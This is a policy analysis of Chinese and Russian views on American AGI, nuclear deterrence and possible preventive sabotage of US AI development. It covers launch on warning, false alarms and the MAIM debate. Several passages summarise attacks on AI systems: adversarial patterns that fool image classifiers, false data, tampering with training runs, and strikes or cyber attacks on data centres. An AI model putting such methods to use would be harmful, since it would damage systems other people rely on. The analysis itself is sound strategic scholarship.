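All this concerns whether China is pursuing AGI, not whether it fears American AGI. A country that thinks it cannot win a race could still fear the winner. But Chan's explanation of Beijing's calm helps with both questions. He thinks Chinese policymakers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, and see AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity, that no country "wins". He also detects a belief that China could quickly catch up. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued in January that Chinese teams can rapidly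 copy a technical path once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric cars.

If China's leaders share that confidence, they have much less reason to see an American breakthrough as a lasting threat. But Yao was speaking for a technology industry, and a car maker that falls behind loses only sales. A country whose nuclear deterrent stopped working for two years might not get the chance to catch up. None of Chan's evidence comes from the officers responsible for China's missiles.

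The most recent assessments are less one-sided. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, calls China's approach a messy and still-developing mixture. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. CNAS adds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into weapons, wealth or influence at a reasonable cost. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still found that China did not "yet" appear determined to race to superintelligence.

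### A Chinese comparison of the two countries

Lu Chuanying, a cyber governance specialist, compared the American and Chinese approaches for Tsinghua CISS in June 2026. He writes that China's strategic documents have not explicitly put forward the concept of AGI. Lu is a Chinese scholar who works on AI policy, so his account supports Chan's reading of those documents over Johnson's.

In Lu's account, the United States follows a "model-centred" approach. Washington supports a few large companies, which use ever more computing power to improve their best models, and tries to preserve their lead with export controls. China follows a "general infrastructure" approach, in which the state builds computing networks and opens up industries so that AI spreads and improves through use. Lu thinks the American approach is more likely to produce a sudden breakthrough but depends heavily on one technical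 method. Lu considers the Chinese approach steadier, but thinks coordination takes more effort and progress towards AGI is harder to predict.

Lu says AGI could reshape the international balance of power, yet he writes about American progress without alarm. He describes both approaches as rational choices, without ranking them. He does not discuss nuclear weapons.

Qi Haotian of Peking University discusses nuclear weapons, which the essay on AGI in the same collection leaves out. He shares the familiar fear that AI-assisted reconnaissance and strike could weaken a country's second-strike capability, and suggests that a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first would help. His argument concerns military AI in general and does not address AGI. Rong and Hu come closer to connecting AGI with nuclear weapons, but they use nuclear deterrence mainly as a comparison.

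Ding and Jiang also write about existing US military AI, and the remedies they propose make sense against a danger that grows gradually.

### Russian statements

There is very little Russian evidence on AGI, and most of it is old. Russia's national AI strategy, which President Putin approved in October 2019, describes universal or "strong" AI that can think and adapt as people do. It treats this as a difficult scientific problem whose solution could bring harm as well as benefits. The warning is about effects on society and does not mention American AI or nuclear forces.

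In 2021, Burenok expected useful AI systems to stay narrow, so he had little reason to worry about AGI. But he wrote before large language models changed many people's expectations, and he may have changed his mind since.

Putin's remark about a monopoly in AI is not evidence that he fears AGI, because people can believe that AI brings great power without expecting it to match human abilities.

These texts do not show what Russian officers or officials thought about AGI or superintelligence in 2025 and 2026. The Western dispute over AGI has been almost entirely about China, so there could easily be Russian articles on the subject that went unnoticed abroad.

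## The countermeasures they propose

Most of the countermeasures that Chinese and Russian authors propose, such as hiding launchers, adding warheads and looking for ways past missile defences, are ones that governments were pursuing decades before modern AI. A country's choice of countermeasures is weak evidence of what it fears, because the same weapon can counter several threats.

| Remedy | Threat it answers | Main weakness |
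|---|---|---|
| Mobility, tunnels and decoys | Software that finds launchers | Launchers have to come out to disperse |
| More launchers and silos | Accurate strikes | The rival may build more too |
| More warheads per missile, hypersonic gliders | Missile defence | No help to a missile destroyed on the ground |
| Faster warning and launch | Nuclear strikes on silos | False alarms |
| Jamming, attacking or fooling sensors | Tracking of launchers and submarines | Can look like preparation for war |
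| Military AI of their own | Faster US decisions | Does little to hide launchers |
| International rules | Accidents and arms races | Inspectors cannot easily check software |

### Ding and Jiang's recommendations

Ding and Jiang, the Shanghai academics who think US AI endangers China's second strike, say China is already making its potentially nuclear-armed weapons more mobile and better at getting through defences, and hiding its retaliatory forces more carefully. Their examples are the DF-41, a mobile ICBM that can carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, and the DF-17, a missile that carries a hypersonic glider and needs no prepared launch site.

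The DF-41's mobility helps it hide, and its extra warheads help against missile defence. In the earlier example, five launchers survived with three warheads each, and about three of the 15 warheads got past 45 interceptors with a 42 per cent hit rate. If each missile carried six warheads, the same interceptors would face 30, enough to fire two at half of them and one at the rest. About 14 warheads would get through, more than four times as many, with the same number of surviving launchers.

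The DF-17 is a weaker example. Ding and Jiang describe it as a weapon for precise short- and medium-range strikes, and the state news report they cite calls it a conventional missile. It could hit US bases in Asia but not the US mainland. The dates also make it unlikely that China built either missile because of AI. Ding and Jiang's source for the DF-41 is from 2017, and the DF-17 appeared in a Beijing parade in October 2019, so engineers must have started work on both before the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017.

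Ding and Jiang mainly want China to improve its own military AI. They suggest that "intelligence power" (智权) may follow land power and sea power in deciding wars, and they call for better chips, networks, data storage and algorithms. Most of this would help in a conventional war but would do little to hide a launcher. They also want better warning and command systems, which would give leaders more time and more accurate information. Yet they warn in the same article that commanders trust machines too much and that an enemy can feed AI false signals. Both problems could affect a Chinese system as easily as an American one.

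Ding and Jiang hope international rules will limit such problems. They propose that people confirm every critical decision about nuclear weapons, that operators rehearse emergencies, and that governments keep immature AI out of weapons. Companies would help write the rules because they now lead the development of much of the technology. Ding and Jiang also suggest that China urge nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. They propose that China and the United States improve their hotlines, notify each other before sensitive military activities, and agree not to mount adversarial attacks on AI in nuclear systems.

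These rules deal mostly with accidents and misunderstandings. None would stop the United States from using AI to search for Chinese launchers, which is one of the main dangers their article describes. The agreement on adversarial attacks could even hurt China. Such an attack gives an AI program input designed to make it fail, and painting a launcher in a pattern that hides it from image-recognition software arguably counts as one. If the United States used the software for nuclear targeting, a broadly worded agreement might forbid China from using this cheap way to hide its launchers.

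### Fooling and attacking the sensors

According to Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng's 2018 report for Tsinghua University gave a defender several options besides stronger silos: attack the enemy's detection devices, deceive the enemy, or "generate adversarial networks". The last probably means generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes that a second program cannot tell from the real thing.

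Deception is the most direct of these remedies against AI. Suppose an attacker has narrowed its search to 10,000 ordinary trucks and 100 launchers, and its software flags 99 of the launchers and ten of the trucks. The attacker needs 872 warheads at Li Bin's rate of eight per moving target. If China sends out 300 decoys that fool the software, the attacker has 409 targets and needs about 3,300 warheads, nearly twice as many as the United States had deployed in 2019. But China cannot test its decoys against the American software, and a decoy that works this year may fail after an update.

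Attacking sensors is more dangerous. A satellite that helps find launchers may also help warn the United States of a nuclear attack, so destroying it could look like the start of one. Chen and Zhu accept that measures to protect retaliatory forces could make both sides less secure and lead to accidental escalation. Ding and Jiang favour electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons, which can sometimes disable a sensor without destroying it. Other Chinese authors have proposed attacking US commercial satellites.

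### Early warning counterstrike

China could also use launch on warning, firing its missiles before an incoming strike can destroy them. Chinese texts call this early warning counterstrike (预警反击), and *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) concludes that China is probably adopting it.

Cheng's evidence includes equipment. Analysts believe China has three early warning satellites, which it describes as communications satellites, and it has built large warning radars at sites including Korla in Xinjiang. US defence intelligence judged in 2024 that China was preparing its newer silos for early warning counterstrike. That year China also fired an ICBM into the Pacific, its first such test outside its own territory in 44 years. One American analyst suggested the crew might have been rehearsing a launch on warning, but the flight alone is not enough evidence to confirm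 this.

The 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, published by the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, says that China could launch an early warning counterstrike, firing once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. The 2020 edition does not mention early warning counterstrike, but it calls for keeping missiles on relatively high alert in peacetime. Researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering, which trains officers for China's land-based missile force, have published several articles on how to measure the performance of an early warning counterstrike system. They argue that such a system would strengthen deterrence and let China respond before a nuclear strike lands.

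A faster launch could save many of China's silo-based missiles. Based on CSIS's estimate of silo survival, China might lose all of 100 armed missiles in silos if it waited, but none if it fired in time. This benefit does not depend on AI, because the United States already knows where the silos are. AI could make early launch more appealing by making mobile launchers easier to find, but Cheng does not report the Rocket Force researchers giving this reason. Today, China could launch only a few missiles on warning because it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage.

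Early launch offers much less protection against conventional weapons and drones. Richter and Tom (2026) note in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and do not follow predictable paths. Radar also cannot show whether a cruise missile carries a nuclear warhead. When PLA researchers write about detecting these weapons, the aim is mainly to shoot them down. A government that feared drone swarms more than nuclear missiles would gain little from early warning counterstrike.

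Chinese officials and officers disagree over whether launch on warning would break China's promise of no first use. The 2013 text says it would not, because the enemy would already have launched. But Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, has said that it would, and has called on every nuclear country to abandon the practice. Ding and Jiang's similar proposal would require China to give up a practice it seems to be adopting.

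### False alarms

The United States guards against false alarms by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. China has both kinds of sensor, so it could follow the same rule. Richter and Tom doubt that it does, because Chinese engineers are working on programs that merge the sensors' data into a single assessment.

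Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 100 and detect 95 per cent of real attacks, independently of each other. If both must confirm an attack, false alarms fall to about one every 10,000 days, or 27 years, but only 90 per cent of real attacks are confirmed. A program that merges their data might detect 99 per cent of real attacks but raise a false alarm once every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years.

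A commander who mainly fears missing an attack would prefer the program. Designers could also make it more cautious, but officers with a few minutes to decide might not be able to tell whether one faulty sensor had caused the warning.

Richter and Tom find signs that the PLA puts speed first. A 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese texts on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real threat. A Rocket Force research director was also praised for removing security measures that slowed command. Other Chinese authors take false alarms seriously. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

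Richter and Tom infer that China prefers technical fixes to political rules that would slow a launch. They acknowledge they cannot be highly confident, since the procedures are secret. Engineers publish papers about sensors but are very unlikely to publish the rules for authorising a nuclear launch, so the lack of public discussion is weak evidence about whether China requires two confirmations.

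### Russia's new delivery systems

Russia has concentrated on getting its warheads past American defences. Stefanovich, the Moscow analyst, attributes its new nuclear delivery systems to US missile defence. He cites President Putin's March 2018 speech to parliament, which presented weapons such as the Avangard hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Putin blamed the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defences. These weapons can manoeuvre around interceptors or approach from unexpected directions. They do not make Russia's launchers harder to find, so they are poor evidence that Moscow fears AI-assisted tracking.

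Stefanovich thinks Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilising than destabilising. He says conventional versions let a country delay using nuclear weapons in a war. But he thinks the United States may eventually have significantly more hypersonic weapons than Russia.

He expects AI to help analyse data from satellites, early warning systems and other radars, which would improve a country's ability to counter enemy reconnaissance. This would help Russia know when it was being watched and move or hide its forces. He presents this as a general benefit of AI and does not describe a Russian programme to protect launchers from American AI.

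Russian strategists have published little on automated command. Perimeter, the partly automatic Soviet command system, predates the current concern about AI by decades, and Stefanovich does not call for a more automatic successor. He thinks a ban on all autonomy in weapons is unrealistic and wants governments to be more open about how operators use decision-support software, including in early warning systems.

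He also calls US efforts to promote "meaningful human control" of nuclear command rather cynical, because the US military itself wants to use AI in that role. He thinks Washington ignores how sensitive the subject is. Moscow might therefore reject an American proposal on human control even if it does not want machines to launch missiles.

Russia's own diplomatic proposal is more relevant to counterforce. Stefanovich describes it as an arms control arrangement that would cover all strategic weapons, nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive, and reduce the incentive to strike first. Without requiring the two sides to agree on a definition of AI, it could limit the missiles and interceptors that AI makes more effective. It would not cover software that only searches satellite images.

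### Why China is building more weapons

China may be expanding its arsenal because it fears for its second-strike capability, but Cheng lists several other explanations. Some analysts see the build-up as a response to US missile defence and other US weapons. Others think China wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, or wants the standing of a great power.

Zhao Tong, who had warned with Li Bin about underwater vehicles, makes a detailed case in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that China's nuclear build-up has political causes. He accepts that better US weapons and surveillance have influenced China, but doubts that they are the main cause. In his account, President Xi believes a stronger nuclear force will persuade Washington to accept China's rise and treat it with more respect. Zhao says Xi also came to think that the United States threatened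 the Communist Party's rule, and sped up the build-up as relations worsened.

Zhao gives four reasons for doubting the technical explanation. US forces had improved gradually, and China had not begun a comparable build-up in response to earlier shocks, such as President Reagan's 1983 missile defence plan. Silos are an inefficient way to counter missile defence. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the expansion, and senior ones had recently argued that China's deterrent was still largely credible. Finally, Beijing stayed silent about its new silos and later denied a significant expansion, even though blaming American weapons would have put pressure on Washington.

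His argument about silos is a strong answer to missile defence but a weaker one to a disarming strike, as he acknowledges. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 new silos, it would use 640. CSIS assumes that it would hold back half of its deployed arsenal for Russia, which would leave about 875 warheads at the 2019 level of 1,750. Only 235 would then remain for China's 132 road-mobile ICBM launchers. At eight warheads per launcher, that is enough to destroy 29. Even empty silos would use up warheads if the attacker could not tell which ones held missiles. The silos could therefore help protect the mobile launchers, even from an enemy that had learned to find them.

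The experts' surprise is also ambiguous evidence. Zhao reports that Xi's government has pushed nuclear experts aside, so they may not know what military planners told him. Beijing's silence could also have a military motive, since admitting publicly that its old force was vulnerable might weaken deterrence. Politics probably mattered a great deal, as Zhao argues, but his evidence does not rule out fear of a disarming strike.

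The dates help separate AI from older fears about US weapons.

| Date | China's nuclear build-up | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Xi tells the missile force to become "powerful" | |
| 2016 | Xi visits the new Rocket Force, in what Zhao considers a likely milestone | |
| April 2017 | | The Pentagon sets up Project Maven |
| August 2018 | | Chen and Zhu warn about AI and mobile launchers |
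| March 2020 | China starts building its silo fields | |
| March 2021 | Xi orders faster work on strategic deterrence | |

If Zhao's dates are right, China had decided to strengthen its nuclear forces before Project Maven existed and before most of the Chinese writing about AI and launchers. AI is therefore very unlikely to have started the build-up. It could have influenced the choice of silos or the decision to build faster, but Zhao attributes the faster pace to worsening relations with Washington. The general fear that the United States might find and destroy China's missiles fits the dates better, because it is much older than the fear of AI.

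### What the diplomatic statements cover

Governments have said more about keeping people in charge of nuclear launches than about using AI to find and destroy another country's nuclear forces. A rule requiring a person to make launch decisions would barely reduce the danger of such an attack. The United States could use AI to find every Chinese launcher and still comply, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

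| Statement | AI in decisions to use force | AI-enabled counterforce |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| China and Russia, May 2025 | A call for cooperation on military AI | Objections to pre-launch attack, but not to AI's part in it |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" | Not named as a threat in Saalman's account |
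| Trump and Xi, agreed May 2026 | Talks on AI's risks and benefits | Not mentioned in the September summaries |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | People should take part in major military decisions | Allowed if a person approves the attack |

The Biden-Xi statement was the clearest on nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had not endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, an international summit document on military AI that also emphasised human control over nuclear use. Saalman describes such summits as Western-driven, so Beijing may have objected to the forum more than to the principle. The broader phrase in the November 2025 white paper could cover conventional weapons aimed at nuclear forces, but it would require only human control over them.

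The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) objects to Golden Dome. According to the South China Morning Post, the two governments also condemned US alliances, the forward deployment of strategic weapons and the militarisation of space. Interfax (2025) quotes them as noting "the need for further cooperation" on military uses of AI.

The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 began under economic officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September during trade consultations. Missile survivability was unlikely to come up in that setting. Later that month the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement and another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set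 up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The incident channel might help with cyber attacks. If a warning network failed during a crisis, Beijing could ask whether an American AI system had caused the fault, although it would have little reason to trust the answer. The channel would help much less with the tracking of launchers, because successful tracking produces no incident to report.

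After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes beyond the 2024 statement because it includes conventional operations, so it would apply to a conventional attack on nuclear forces. But it would still permit such an attack if a person approved it.

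Yuan describes Beijing's proposal that countries promise not to use AI-enabled weapons against each other's strategic assets. This would address the threat more directly, because it would forbid an attack even if a human approved it. But it would not forbid using AI to search for those assets, and governments could not inspect each other's software for preparations for such an attack.

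## Whether they favour preventive action against US AI development

The Chinese and Russian writers who worry about US military AI mostly want to hide missiles, build more of them and negotiate rules. None of those named so far openly recommends attacking or sabotaging American AI laboratories before their work matures. Several Western writers still expect Beijing or Moscow to do this, and some sentences in the Chinese texts seem to support it when quoted out of context.

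Preventive action aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, for example by destroying a data centre in Texas because engineers there are training a model that might one day help find China's submarines. Pre-emptive action responds to an attack believed to be imminent, for example by destroying US bombers as they prepare to take off.

### Five kinds of action

Policy papers and press reports often describe very different actions as attacks on AI. Evidence that a government would take one of these actions is weak evidence that it would take another.

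| Action | Closest Chinese evidence | Closest Russian evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime attack on AI laboratories or data centres | Two articles condemn an American proposal to do this to China | None found |
| Covert sabotage | Officials deny hacking and accuse the US of preparing sabotage | None found on AI |
| Wartime attack on military AI | Articles on misleading AI and disabling Starlink | Warnings that commercial satellites may be targets |
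| Espionage or copying | US accusations, which Beijing rejects | None found on AI |
| Diplomatic and political efforts to slow a rival | Calls for international rules; US accusations of covert influence | State media stories critical of US data centres |

Attacks and sabotage can count as preventive action if they happen in peacetime. Disabling an enemy's targeting system during a war does not count, because that is ordinary fighting. Spying to copy a model doesn't count either, because the original keeps running, nor does diplomacy for stricter rules, because it uses no force.

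An author favours preventive action only if they recommend attacking a rival's development of future AI, before any war, to stop the rival from getting it. Describing such an attack, or warning that someone else might launch one, doesn't count.

### The prediction of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known prediction that rivals would sabotage American AI. It predicts that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower all others, so its rivals would not wait to see how it behaved.

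"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe measures that a rival could take. The rival begins by spying on AI projects. It may then secretly tamper with training runs, the long computations that produce a model, to make the model worse. If that fails, it can openly launch cyber attacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally use bombs or missiles.

MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but nuclear powers hold back because the other side could retaliate after being attacked, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this reverses Cold War logic, because peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a disarming first strike, and MAIM would make first strikes a permanent policy.

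The prediction of preventive action is closely related to the fear for nuclear deterrents. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might "undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". A Chinese leader who believed this would have a much stronger reason to act than one who feared only better software for finding mobile missile launchers.

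The case for MAIM rests on what China and Russia would have reason to do, and its supporters offer almost no evidence of what people there think. None of the 52 references in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues is a Chinese or Russian strategic text. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece by MAIM's authors, predicts that Xi and Putin "would not stand idly by" if a US monopoly were imminent, but cites neither man. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones.

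Their reason for this assumption is that intelligence services and military hackers spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake. That is probably true, but armed forces also prepare for many wars that their governments never start. Preparation therefore shows only that leaders would have the option to disrupt a rival's technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They quote no Russian source for this either. The possibility is worrying because Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China and much less chance of catching up in AI.

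### Putting numbers on the prediction

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into steps and gives each a probability. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a US monopoly on artificial superintelligence (ASI) to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war.

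The chance of effective Chinese action is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. Multiplying by 0.6 again gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence.

These are one researcher's estimates, drawn mainly from a debate among Western authors. Chinese writing is most useful for testing the first figure. If most of Beijing's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found, 70 per cent looks high for now. Lowering it to 20 per cent would reduce the chance of effective Chinese action to 12 per cent. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, but he expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI improves.

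Delaying an AI project by six months would also require a lot of destruction. Suppose a project would take 12 months with all its computing power, and its speed depends only on that power. To stretch it to 18 months, an attacker would have to destroy a third of the computers on the first day and prevent their replacement. If the project used 100 data centres of equal size, the attacker would have to destroy 34. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

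Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects depend on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also point to weak security at laboratories and fragile supply chains for chips. If one giant site does most of the computing, a single act of sabotage could have a large effect. A cyber attack that corrupts the model itself might delay a project by months without damaging any computers, unless engineers notice and restore an earlier copy.

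An attacker also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest watching for AI systems that design their successors without human researchers. They think this stage would last months or years before producing superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond.

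This debate has taken place almost entirely among Western authors. Three web searches in Chinese for replies to MAIM returned only English-language pages by Westerners, and nobody ran a matching search in Russian. Chinese strategists may have discussed MAIM in journals that ordinary search engines cover badly, so these results don't show that they have ignored it.

### "Striking first"

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu warn that AGI would make "striking first" the best defence. Of the Chinese statements, this one most resembles a call for preventive attack, though they did not mean it as advice.

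Rong and Hu do not call for preventive action or mention attacking the laboratories that would develop AGI, but their reasoning could be extended to support such action. If AGI weapons give an advantage to whoever fires first, the safest time to attack is before the rival has any. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

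The article would favour preventive action only if it advised China to stop a rival from completing AGI, for example by disabling its data centres. Rong and Hu seem to have little faith in cyber weapons, the most likely means of doing this, since they remark in passing that early hopes for these weapons proved somewhat exaggerated.

### Attacking AI in wartime

Chinese military writers write more about attacking AI that an enemy is already using. They often divide military AI into data, algorithms and computing power. Attackers can feed a system false data, as Xu Lin and his co-authors described in *PLA Daily*. They can also design inputs that an algorithm misreads, such as a pattern on a truck that makes a classifier identify it as a bus. They can reduce computing power by destroying servers, cutting their electricity or jamming the links between servers and troops.

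An attack on computing power comes closest to preventive action, because the same data centre may run today's military software and train next year's model. But a commander who hits it to blind enemy drones is trying to win the current battle, which makes sense only during or just before a war. A preventive attacker would be trying to stop the next model from being built.

Chinese writing about Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by the American company SpaceX, offers a useful comparison. In April 2022 Ren Yuanzhen and colleagues at a military-linked tracking institute in Beijing published a paper on countering Starlink in the journal *Modern Defence Technology*. They wanted China to be able to disable some of the satellites and disrupt the system that controls the network, using both physical and non-physical means.

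Nobody had used Starlink against China, and SpaceX was still expanding it. The paper shows that Chinese military engineers can publicly discuss disabling an American company's technology because of a threat it may pose later. But it would support preventive action only if it recommended disabling satellites before a conflict to stop the network from growing, rather than just developing the means to disable them.

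Russian officials made their warnings about satellites during a war. In autumn 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. Western governments also blame Russia for an earlier cyber attack, which disabled thousands of modems on the US company Viasat's satellite network as the invasion began in February 2022. Russia attacked Viasat because Ukraine's forces used its network, not to stop the company from developing new technology.

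| Text | Target | Timing | What would make it preventive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and Hu, 2025 | An enemy with AGI weapons | When war threatens | Advice to stop a rival from completing AGI |
| Chinese articles on countering military AI | Data, algorithms and computing power | During a war | Advice to disrupt model training in peacetime |
| Chinese Starlink paper, 2022 | A commercial satellite network | Mainly concerned with developing the means | Advice to disable it before a conflict to stop its growth |
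| Russian satellite warnings, 2022 | Commercial satellites helping Ukraine | During a war | A threat against systems that no enemy yet uses |

The reasoning about satellites could easily extend to AI companies that work for the US military. In March 2026 China's defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, commented on reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Jiang warned that the future in the film *The Terminator* could come true and said China opposes "taking advantage of the lead in AI and other emerging technologies".

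Jiang was objecting on China's behalf to the United States using a lead in AI for military purposes, which is close to the fear that MAIM's supporters attribute to Beijing. But he appealed for ethical restraint, and he did not threaten the companies in the remarks TRT World quotes.

### Strikes on data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a country at war with the United States may hit commercial data centres. They are weak evidence about whether a country would attack to prevent AI development, because Iran was already at war and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop an American company from building superintelligence.

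American writers have discussed preventive strikes on Chinese AI more openly than Chinese writers have discussed strikes on American AI. In August 2026 CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government rehearse how, and in what circumstances, it might act to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommended preparing to steal the technology if China got there first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, also listed possible military strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, including strikes before China has developed it.

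Chinese media responded within days. In *"Extremely reckless"* (2026), the news site Guancha accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It argued that "technological competition is not a reason to declare war", and that military uses of AI must stay under human control. The headline's charge of recklessness echoes William Hartung, an American arms analyst whom Guancha quotes as warning of a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha also conceded that a think tank's report is not a US government decision.

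A day later Kankan News (2026), a Shanghai news outlet, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Peng said Americans were starting to treat AGI like a nuclear weapon that they had to contain. He thought this was a mistake, because AGI would be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet, and nobody would call the internet a weapon. He saw the proposal as a sign that Washington was growing impatient in its competition with China.

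Peng's comparison of AGI to the internet is weaker than it sounds, because armed forces use the internet and attack each other through it, even though it is not a weapon. If AGI became the foundation for almost all technology, that would include new sensors and missiles, which is why Rong and Hu take it so seriously.

Both responses rest on principles that would apply equally to a Chinese attack on American data centres, such as the principle that competition does not justify war. But neither article considers such an attack, and people are usually quicker to condemn an attack on their own country than one by it. Both articles are also media commentary, which does not commit China's government to anything. Neither mentions Iran's strikes in the Gulf, and no Russian comment on those strikes or on the CNAS proposal has come to light.

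American talk of striking Chinese data centres could encourage Chinese planners to prepare similar strikes. They might hope that being able to hit American data centres in return would deter Washington from attacking first. A future PLA article calling for weapons that can hit data centres would therefore not prove that China wants to stop American AI development, since its author might have retaliation in mind.

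### Sabotage and spying

Published texts are a poor guide to covert sabotage because its planners have to keep it secret. Western governments have accused Russian military intelligence of arson and other sabotage in Europe in recent years, and even a careful reader of *Military Thought* could not have learned the targets in advance.

Most of the evidence about Chinese sabotage consists of accusations. In August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains from two hacking platforms that they said Chinese state hackers used against American critical infrastructure. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China "firmly opposes hacking". He accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, and of preparing for large-scale destructive operations (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

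If both governments are right about each other, each has prepared to sabotage the other's infrastructure for reasons that need not involve AI. These preparations could still be used against AI development. US agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had entered American energy, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis, and a long enough power cut would shut down a data centre. But China would have an obvious use for power cuts in a war over Taiwan, so the ability to cause them is not evidence of a plan to stop AGI.

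The evidence about copying concerns AI more directly. Lohn (2026), an American specialist in AI and cyber security who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, told a US congressional commission that China's acquisition of AI technology continues a long history of taking foreign technology and data. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically training their models on the outputs of American ones. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the reports but replied that China's progress came from its own scientific strength and open cooperation.

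Copying American AI models gives China a reason not to sabotage the laboratories that build them. A country that learns from its rival's models needs those models to exist, and a hacker who damages a laboratory's computers will probably lose access to them. Suppose China would trail the United States by two years without copying and by six months with it. If sabotage delayed the Americans by six months but ended the copying, the gap would grow from six months to 18.

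If American laboratories became too secure to copy from, China would have less to lose from preventive action and would know less about what they were building. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might therefore want the laboratories to stop short of the strictest security. Few laboratories are likely to agree, since weaker security would also let in criminals. Copying also has limits, because a country with fewer chips may be unable to run a stolen model widely enough to keep up.

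### Slowing a rival without attacking it

China can also try to shape the rules and politics of AI. Some of its diplomacy aims mainly to keep partners and markets. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports Lin Jian's response to an American plan to tell members of a US-led AI partnership that they could not join rival initiatives. Lin said every country may choose its own partners. Tsinghua CISS wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level US-China meetings, because instability in one country can spread quickly to others.

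Some Americans see China's proposals for AI regulation as an attempt to slow the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that the proposed regulations would probably hurt the United States more than China, because it expects China to avoid complying (NIPP 2026). Rules that only the United States obeyed would slow it, but this argument is a prediction about how China would behave under an agreement that does not exist, not evidence of what Chinese diplomats intend.

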